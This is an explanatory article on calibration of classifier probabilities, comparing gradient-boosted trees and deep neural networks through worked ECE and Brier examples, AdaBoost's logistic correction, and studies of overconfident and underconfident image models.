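# Calibration of gradient-boosted trees and deep neural networks

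## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated?

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or loan applications, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers output a probability for each class as well as a predicted class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. For example, if a calibrated system assigns a 10% chance of cancer to each of 1,000 patients, about 100 of them have it (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*). Weather forecasters were working on calibration by the 1960s, according to *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022).

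Gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, often used for tables of data) and deep neural networks (the models behind most image and language software) can both be miscalibrated, although boosted trees have a reputation for better calibration and neural networks for overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) noted that neural networks in 2005 typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, and showed that the networks of 2017 often did not. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on correcting probabilities, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) list boosted trees among the classical models with documented miscalibration.

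### The definition

Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Write $f(X)$ for the probability that the model gives to class 1 on input $X$, and $Y$ for the true label. The model is calibrated when

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that it outputs. In words: gather all the inputs that received the probability $p$, and a share $p$ of them belongs to class 1. The condition is about groups of inputs, so it leaves a lot of room for error on single ones. If half the patients in a group have a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%, a model that gives all of them 10% is perfectly calibrated.

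With more than two classes, the model outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, and calibration can be defined in more than one way. Full calibration requires that, among inputs that receive the list $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$, class $k$ occurs with frequency $p_k$, for every $k$. Top-class calibration considers only the largest probability, called the model's confidence, and requires that predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time. Suppose a diagnostic model always gives 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to everything else, while the true frequencies are 50%, 30% and 20%. Its top-class calibration is perfect because its top prediction, a benign tumour, is correct 50% of the time, but it gives aggressive cancer only a third of its true probability.

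Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that top-class calibration is the most common form in the literature. Even with two classes, it is a weaker condition than calibration of the class 1 probability. A model could be right 80% of the time when it gives 0.9 to class 1, and every time when it gives 0.9 to class 0. If the two kinds of prediction are equally common, the model is right 90% of the time at 0.9 confidence, and top-class calibration looks perfect. So a study that checks the probability of class 1 and a study that checks confidence may disagree about the same model.

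A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. The same model can be both at different confidence levels. In an example from *CalArena*, the true frequency is 0.5 where the model predicts 0.6, and 0.99 where it predicts 0.9.

### How a model arrives at a probability

Many classifiers first compute an unbounded score, the logit, and then squash it into a probability. With two classes the squashing function is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98; a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. With several classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

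$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss on examples with known labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a probability of zero gives infinity. In expectation, the true probabilities give the lowest possible cross-entropy. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Boosted trees and neural networks both usually train on cross-entropy, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit both would be calibrated. Any difference in their calibration has to come from limited data or an imperfect fit.

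A decision tree sends each row of a table through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "income above 30,000?" and "missed a payment in the past year?", until the row reaches an end point, called a leaf. In the simplest kind of tree, the predicted probability of class 1 for a new row is the share of training rows in its leaf that belong to class 1. If a leaf has 20 training rows and 5 are defaults, the predicted probability of default is 0.25. Trees with many tests have leaves with few training rows, often all of the same class, giving probabilities of 0 or 1.

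The two standard ways to combine trees are boosting and averaging. Boosting builds small trees one after another, each chosen to reduce the loss left by the earlier ones. Their leaves contain small corrections to a logit rather than frequencies, and the final probability is the sigmoid of the summed corrections. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known boosting programs. A random forest grows many trees separately, each on a random sample of the rows and features, and outputs the mean of their probabilities. This mean reaches 0 or 1 only if every tree does, whereas a boosted model can get arbitrarily close to either with enough corrections in one direction.

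A deep neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The outputs of the last layer are the logits. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts all of them in the direction that lowers cross-entropy on a small batch of examples. Large networks often have enough weights to fit every training label exactly.

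### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The definition of calibration calls for groups of inputs with identical predictions. Real models rarely output the same probability twice, so the usual approach is to sort predictions into bins, for instance fifteen intervals of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ one computes the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, which is the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

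$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. Of the 60, 48 are right, an accuracy of 0.8. Of the 40, 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

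A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one at (0.9, 0.8), which is 0.1 below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Studies of two-class problems often plot the probability of class 1 instead. In those diagrams, an overconfident model has points above the diagonal on the left (it predicts 0.1 where the frequency is 0.2) and below it on the right, so its curve is flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident model's curve is steeper. As Guo and colleagues point out, a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve very few of them.

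### Calibration error and refinement error

ECE is one of many measures; Lane counted 82. Proper scoring rules are an older family that measures the quality of the probabilities as a whole. Besides log loss, the most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. In the example, the event is that the prediction is right. The 60 predictions at 0.9 contribute 48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² = 10.2, and the 40 at 0.6 contribute 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6, so the Brier score is 19.8/100 = 0.198.

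Every proper score splits exactly into two parts. With $C$ for the true frequency of the event among inputs that share a prediction, the Brier score splits as

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[C(1-C)].$$

The first term is the calibration error, the squared distance between predictions and frequencies. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. The second is the refinement error, the uncertainty that would remain if each prediction were replaced by the true frequency for its group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192. The two add up to 0.198. (Some works, among them Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, sum the squares over all classes, which doubles these figures when there are two.)

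Refinement error measures how poorly the predictions separate the classes. It makes up 97% of the score in this example, so a good score is weak evidence of calibration. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is calibrated but useless for telling dogs from cats. The table compares it with the example, assuming that the example also comes from a task with two equally common classes.

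| Model | ECE | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement | Brier: total | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| The example, with 0.9 corrected to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The overconfident model beats the perfectly calibrated one on both scores because it uses information in the images. Similarly, if boosted trees have a lower log loss than a network on a tabular dataset, we can't tell from the total loss alone whether the trees are better calibrated or just separate the classes better.

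The change in score from correcting a model's probabilities, without changing the model itself, isolates calibration. The second row of the table is an example. Berta and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that, in general, the calibration error equals the drop in loss that the best possible correction of the model's outputs would achieve, and the refinement error is the loss that remains.

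### Post-hoc recalibration

Corrections of this kind go by the name of post-hoc recalibration. One takes a trained model, collects its predictions on held-out data, and fits a function from predicted probabilities to better ones. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, divides all the logits by a single number $T$:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k\ \text{softmax}(z/T)_k.$$

The method chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises every confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With only one number to fit, the method needs little data, but it cannot adjust different confidence levels separately. In the two-class example, $T = 1.58$ would correct 0.9 to 0.8 but would also lower the already correct 0.6 to 0.56, so the fitted $T$ would fall between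 1 and 1.58.

Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ to the score $z$ of a two-class model, giving the probability $\sigma(az+b)$. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out data. Either method could change a prediction of 0.9 to 0.8 and leave 0.6 unchanged. Isotonic regression needs more data to do this reliably, and it can map different predictions to the same value, which may raise the refinement error. How well these methods work on real models differs between tabular and image data.

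### Where ECE misleads

Most published comparisons report ECE, although alternatives exist. ECE ignores refinement, so a model can score well without distinguishing between inputs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten animals, seven of them cats. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0. On new data from the same source, its ECE would be close to 0, as it would for any model that always outputs the base rate.

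High accuracy also lowers ECE. Panchenko and colleagues proved that if a model is overconfident on nearly all its predictions, its ECE cannot be larger than one minus its accuracy on them, because confidence cannot exceed 1. A network that assigned 100% confidence to every prediction and was right 98% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.02, but an infinite log loss. The effect appears in the results of Guo and colleagues, where ECE was unusually low on two datasets, at 0.44% on photographs of house numbers and 0.85% on Reuters news articles. Both datasets were also very easy, with error rates of 1.98% and 2.97%, and relative to those error rates the miscalibration was comparable to that on the other datasets.

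The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.6 in the worked example had been right, the ECE with two bins would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With one bin it would be 0, because average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.78, and the overconfidence in one group would cancel the underconfidence in the other. Cancellation inside bins can only hide error, so with unlimited data the binned figure is never above the true one. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect on a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes, after recalibrating it with Platt scaling. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that the true figure was at least twice that. (They used a root-mean-square version of the error and found the same pattern with ECE.) A different problem arises when predictions cluster on a few values,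 because a small shift in a bin's edge can move many of them into another bin. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which studied the confidence that language models state in words, going from 10 bins to 20 changed one model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Using more bins doesn't solve this, because each bin then holds fewer predictions and its accuracy becomes noisier. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) treats the number of bins as a trade-off between these two errors. Noise pushes ECE upwards because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences as the worked example, 60 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 predictions by chance alone, so the 0.06 in the example is weak evidence of miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of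 the error, that this upward bias fades only when there are few bins relative to the number of samples.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error was known. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than the customary bins of equal width. They also found that detecting an error of 2%, again with the root-mean-square version, requires more than 10,000 test examples. With fewer than 500, only an error above 10% can be detected reliably.

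Those numbers are a problem for tabular data, where test sets are often small and calibration errors are small too. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used the predictions of 176 two-class models on real tables, including boosted trees and neural networks, and generated artificial labels so that each model's true calibration error was known. The median true error was 0.012. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of the trials. On a table with a few thousand test rows, a difference of one percentage point in ECE between a boosted model and a network is therefore weak evidence that the one with the lower ECE is better calibrated.

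## Why were boosted trees the badly calibrated ones in 2005?

The calibration errors of boosted trees in 2005 were large enough to see in a reliability diagram. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, particle-physics event classification and two medical tasks. It trained each model on 4,000 cases with 14 to 200 features, used another 1,000 cases for recalibration, and tested on 4,366 to 35,222 cases. Six of the eight test sets had more than 10,000 cases, roughly the number that Roelofs and colleagues later found was needed to detect an error of two percentage points.

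Boosted trees had an S-shaped calibration curve on seven of the eight problems. Almost all their predictions were in the middle of the range. When they predicted 0.2, class 1 occurred less than 20% of the time, and when they predicted 0.8, it occurred more than 80% of the time, so they were underconfident. The exception was the ADULT dataset, where boosting overfitted so quickly that the best model had only four trees. With more trees, the curve was S-shaped on ADULT too.

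Boosted stumps (trees with one split) and support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, had the same S-shaped curve. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, made the opposite error, pushing its predictions towards 0 and 1. The curves mostly followed the diagonal for neural networks, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features passed through a sigmoid) and bagged trees (an average of trees grown on random samples of the rows). Random forests were well calibrated on some problems but not others.

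Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also measured squared error and log loss before and after correcting the predictions with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks scored best before correction, but boosted trees scored best after it. Correction left bagged trees' scores about the same and made the networks' slightly worse. The study chose the best variant of each method separately with and without correction, so a poor choice of settings doesn't explain why boosted trees gained so much. Recalibration doesn't make a model better at separating the classes, so boosted trees must already have been the best at that, and poor calibration kept them from scoring best before correction.

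### How AdaBoost builds its vote

These boosted trees came from AdaBoost, an older algorithm than the gradient boosting in XGBoost and similar programs. AdaBoost labels the two classes +1 and −1 and starts by giving every training row the same weight. It then repeats three steps:

1. Grow a tree $h_m$ on the weighted rows. The tree answers +1 or −1 for each row.
2. Find the share $\varepsilon_m$ of the total weight that belongs to rows the tree got wrong, and give the tree a voting weight of $\alpha_m = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_m}{\varepsilon_m}$. An error of 0.3 earns a voting weight of 0.42, and an error of 0.45 earns 0.10.
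3. Multiply the weight of the wrong rows by $e^{\alpha_m}$ and that of the correct rows by $e^{-\alpha_m}$.

The score of an input is the weighted sum of the answers, $F(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m h_m(x)$, and its sign gives the predicted class. After each round, a row's weight is proportional to $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $y$ is its true label. The exponential loss is the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$ over the training rows, and each round lowers it.

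To get a number between 0 and 1, the 2005 study used the share of the voting weight that went to class +1:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_{m:\,h_m(x)=+1} \alpha_m}{\sum_m \alpha_m}.$$

Nothing in the training makes this normalised vote match a frequency, even though it looks like a probability. It reaches 1 only if every tree agrees, and AdaBoost's weighting discourages this. Suppose an easy row scores 3 in favour of its true class and a borderline row scores 0. The easy row's weight is $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, and the borderline row's is 1. A new tree can therefore lower the loss by getting the borderline row right even if it gets several easy rows wrong.

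*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012), a companion paper also presented in 2005, connects this to an earlier observation by Schapire and colleagues about margins. The margin of a row is the share of the vote for its true class minus the share for the other class. AdaBoost gives up margin on easy rows to gain it on hard ones. On one problem the paper follows, the votes moved away from 0 and 1 and gathered on either side of 0.5 as the number of trees grew from 1 to 1,024. An input that almost certainly belongs to class +1 might then get 70% of the vote, which makes the model underconfident if we read the vote as a probability.

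### The score as half the log-odds

There is a better way to read the score. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, worked out which score gives the lowest expected exponential loss. If an input belongs to class +1 with probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$p\,e^{-F} + (1-p)\,e^{F}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $F$ to zero gives $e^{2F} = p/(1-p)$, and so

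$$F = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best score is half the logarithm of the odds. An input with a true probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 and should get a score of 0.69. Solving for the probability gives what the companion paper calls the logistic correction:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2F}}.$$

The vote and the correction can give very different probabilities for the same input. If 60 of 100 trees choose class +1 and each tree has a voting weight of 0.1, the normalised vote is 0.6. The score is 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2, which the correction turns into 0.98. With 1,000 trees split in the same proportion, the vote is still 0.6, but the score is 20 and the corrected probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁷.

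Writing $A$ for the sum of the voting weights, the correction is the same as passing the vote through a sigmoid with slope $4A$:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(4A\,(f - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr).$$

Platt scaling has the same form as the correction, but it fits its slope to held-out data. The correction's slope depends on how long boosting has run and how well each tree did on the training rows.

Friedman and colleagues also proposed LogitBoost, which adds trees to reduce log loss instead of exponential loss. The same score minimises both losses in expectation, so with unlimited data the choice between them makes no difference. They noted that both losses keep falling as the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1, even when the model already classifies every training row correctly, which matters when data is limited.

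### Why the correction failed for full trees

In the companion paper, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used the same eight problems to test the logistic correction and a version of AdaBoost that minimises log loss. They tried up to 8,192 rounds of boosting with one-split trees. For full decision trees, they tried ten tree-growing methods and up to 2,048 rounds. The table gives the cross-entropy of the best models, averaged over the eight problems.

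| Source of the probabilities | One-split trees | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised vote | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Vote after Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Vote after isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| Logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

(The figures must use base-2 logarithms, on which a model that always answers 0.5 scores 1 and not 0.693. On the particle-physics problem, which has two equally common classes, even the recalibrated full trees scored 0.79.)

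For one-split trees, the results matched the theory. The correction did about as well as Platt scaling while needing no held-out data, and log-loss boosting did only slightly worse. For full trees, the correction gave worse probabilities than the raw vote on seven of the eight problems. Log-loss boosting beat the raw vote on four problems and lost on the other four, and it did much worse than Platt scaling on most of the eight. In telling the letters A–M from N–Z, for example, log-loss boosting scored 0.346, compared with 0.390 for the raw vote and 0.145 for Platt scaling.

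The difference comes from how much of the training data each kind of tree can fit. A sum of one-split trees can't represent interactions between features, so on most real data some training rows stay misclassified, which limits how large the scores grow. Full trees can usually separate the two classes completely. Once every training row has a score of the right sign, scaling up all the scores always lowers the loss, so they keep growing. The sigmoid then turns them into probabilities near 0 or 1 for new inputs too, even those whose class is uncertain. Stopping early didn't solve the problem here, since the results are for the best number of rounds among those tried. Even trees with two levels of splits were complex enough for Platt scaling to beat the correction.

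Boosting can therefore be underconfident or overconfident. The normalised vote gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while the corrected score and log-loss boosting of full trees gave probabilities too close to 0 and 1. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost normally train on log loss, so the S-shaped curves of 2005 are poor evidence about them. The results for log-loss boosting are more relevant, although these libraries normally use small trees and other safeguards to limit how fast the scores grow.

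Platt scaling worked because it used held-out rows, which show how often a given vote is right on data the trees were not fitted to. It helped boosted trees even when the calibration set was small. It did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 1,000 calibration cases, and the two performed almost identically with more.

### Good classifiers with bad probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of a single case in real data, so Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007) simulated data with known probabilities in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*. They tested LogitBoost and AdaBoost with the logistic correction, mostly using trees with eight leaves. In the simplest simulation, the inputs were points in a square, and the probability of class +1 was 1 near the centre and fell steadily to 0 further out. After 5 rounds on 1,000 training points, both methods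 reproduced this pattern fairly well. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave nearly every point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and AdaBoost had the same problem to a lesser degree. The boundary at 0.5, which decides the predicted class, stayed accurate throughout.

In a simulation with ten features, Mease and colleagues followed the test points whose true probability was between 0.7 and 0.8. The half-log-odds formula gives these points scores between 0.42 and 0.69, but their median AdaBoost score grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds and passed 6 by round 800, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. One could get any probability above 0.5 for these points by choosing when to stop. This growth doesn't reduce accuracy, because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the score.

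The amount of overfitting depended on the number of training rows and the unavoidable error rate. With 5,000 rows, ten features and an unavoidable error rate of 3%, neither LogitBoost nor corrected AdaBoost overfitted its probabilities much by round 800, because nearly all the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When the unavoidable error rate rose to 22%, LogitBoost clearly overfitted but corrected AdaBoost did not. With 500 rows and the same 22% rate, both did badly. The average squared distance from the true probability was 0.19, so a typical estimate was off by about 0.44.

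Boosting one-split trees could also produce poor probabilities. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 5,000 rows, the probabilities got worse from the first round and were never as good as a constant prediction, even though classification error was falling. The companion paper's good result for one-split trees therefore doesn't always hold, and none of the problems it tested had more than 200 features.

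Mease and colleagues then recovered usable probabilities from AdaBoost without relying on the size of its score. To find the inputs with a probability above 0.9, they put nine copies of every class −1 row into the training data, which moves the 0.9 boundary to 0.5, where AdaBoost is accurate. They repeated this for nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, adjusting the class mix each time, and combined the answers into one estimate. They had to add a little random noise to the copies because AdaBoost treats identical rows as one row with a larger starting weight, and the effect of starting weights fades over many rounds. In the noisy simulation with 500 rows, the squared distance fell from 0.19 to 0.07. As with Platt scaling, the trees contained useful information about the probabilities that the logistic correction didn't recover.

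These results became part of a dispute over whether boosting is a form of logistic regression, as Friedman and colleagues had proposed. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, argued that this view predicts overfitting that often fails to appear in AdaBoost's classifications. The view also suggests that LogitBoost should handle noisy labels better than AdaBoost. In their simulation with 200 training rows and a 10% unavoidable error rate, LogitBoost instead had the higher classification error in 96 of 100 runs, by 3.1 percentage points on average. The two algorithms also differ in how they compute each step, so the simulation doesn't show that log loss itself caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on a proper scoring rule is enough to make boosting reliable.

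### The networks in the comparison

To explain why the neural networks did so well, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that a network with a single sigmoid output is like a linear classifier on learned features, with a calibrating sigmoid on top. In that respect it resembles a boosted model after Platt scaling. I think this can only be part of the answer, because log-loss boosting also has a sigmoid on top and was still poorly calibrated with full trees.

 

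Size is a likely difference between the neural networks and the boosted trees. *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008), a later comparison that shares an author with the 2005 study, used networks with one layer of 8, 16 or 32 units between input and output. It also used early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out data stop improving. On a problem with 54 features, like one of the eight in the 2005 study, a network with 32 such units has about 1,800 adjustable weights, fewer than half the number of training cases. A network of that size is much less able than a sum of full trees to fit every label and then inflate its scores.

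The 2005 finding that networks were well calibrated came from two-class problems with a few thousand training cases and at most 200 features. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 had many more layers and weights, and most of them classified images into ten or more classes.

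## How overconfident are deep neural networks, in 2017 and now?

The view that deep networks are overconfident comes largely from a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues. Its best-known example compares two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image so that they respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

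The table shows the ECE of these and some other networks in the study. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Dataset | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
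| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |

The test sets had 10,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, so sampling noise can't explain the larger errors. But 16.5% was the highest ECE in the study, and most networks had an ECE between 4 and 10%. The two ImageNet networks have more layers than the CIFAR ResNet, but their ECE was little more than a third of the ResNet's on CIFAR-100, so depth alone doesn't determine how overconfident a network is. The ImageNet networks also had far more training images, 1.3 million compared with 45,000.

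Miscalibration didn't require many classes either. A network trained on about 7,000 sentences from film reviews to label each as positive or negative had an ECE of 6.6%. Its training set was not much larger than those of the well-calibrated networks of 2005.

Temperature scaling removed most of the error in all six rows of the table, and on CIFAR-100 it left the ResNet with a lower ECE than LeNet. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate scaling factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal, so the ResNet's logits were too large by roughly the same factor for every class. A more flexible correction, which mixes the logits of all the classes, had too many parameters for the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

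### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

To look for the cause of the problem, Guo and colleagues varied four features of the networks. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters per layer, and 14-layer ResNets of different widths. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network during training to keep their distribution stable, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but made calibration worse at both low and high learning rates.

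Weight decay shrinks the weights at every training step. In a 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore tends to leave it too low for good calibration. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used at most a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of this. The depth and width experiments used one type of network on one dataset, and a larger network also fits its training labels more closely, so the experiments don't show whether size itself matters. Guo and colleagues' suggested explanation, that higher confidence still lowers the log loss once the training labels are fitted, also applies to boosted full trees.

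### The image networks of 2021

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether calibration had kept getting worse after 2017, as it should have if larger and more accurate networks were always more overconfident. The study covered 180 image models from 16 families and used 40,000 ImageNet images for testing and another 10,000 for temperature scaling.

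Two of the newer families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not rely on convolution. Both cut an image into patches. ViT computes how much information each patch should take from every other patch, while MLP-Mixer combines the patches with plain layers of weights. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets, were all more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017 and AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Most of the models were still slightly overconfident.

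Size still had some effect. After temperature scaling, the larger models in most families had a higher ECE but made fewer errors. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller one. At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap.

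Pretraining on more images made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For the smallest model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, and concluded that architecture is probably a major cause. This argument by elimination is weak because the families also differ in other parts of their training. The differences that remain after temperature scaling are also small enough for the choice of bins to matter. Among BiT models, whether the more accurate ones had a higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins.

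### Networks that are underconfident

One family in the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. Underconfidence looked much more common in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), where Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan tested released ImageNet models on 25,000 images. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, so they also computed a version without the absolute value, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, and weighted it by the number of classes affected. The table shows some of their results.

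| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.9% | 3.3% | overconfident |
| ResNet-34 | 71.2% | 4.0% | overconfident |
| ViT | 83.3% | 2.2% | slightly overconfident |
| ConvNeXt | 83.5% | 3.6% | slightly underconfident |
| BEiT | 85.9% | 5.7% | underconfident |
| Swin Transformer | 84.4% | 8.7% | underconfident |
| EfficientNet | 75.6% | 14.5% | underconfident |

The underconfident models include both transformers and convolutional networks such as EfficientNet. Their calibration errors can be larger than those of overconfident models with the same accuracy. An overconfident model that is right 84% of the time can't have an ECE above 16%, because confidence can't exceed 100%, but an underconfident model's confidence can fall much further than 16 points below its accuracy.

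*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the same reversal in three recent models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were all underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

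Hekler and colleagues describe this as a new trade-off between accuracy and calibration. But temperature scaling largely removes it, reducing ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was then also slightly better calibrated. As with the 2017 ResNets, its main problem was the overall scale of its logits, though they were too small rather than too large.

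This comparison included only six models, with one released set of weights for each, and another set of weights can give a different result. The ConvNeXt that Ao and colleagues tested had an ECE of 3.6%, less than half that of the ConvNeXt in this comparison. They also found their Swin Transformer clearly underconfident, whereas Hekler and colleagues put a different version of Swin among the older models, which they describe as overconfident. A name like "ConvNeXt" or "Swin" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model will be overconfident or underconfident.

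The ranking of architectures also changed on medical images. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four tasks:

- breast ultrasound (780 images, two classes)
- chest X-rays for pneumonia (5,586 images, two classes)
- skin lesions (10,015 images, seven classes)
- retinal scans (109,309 images, four classes)

On all four, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. On ImageNet, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves corrected calibration better than temperature scaling did, but on the medical images temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections.

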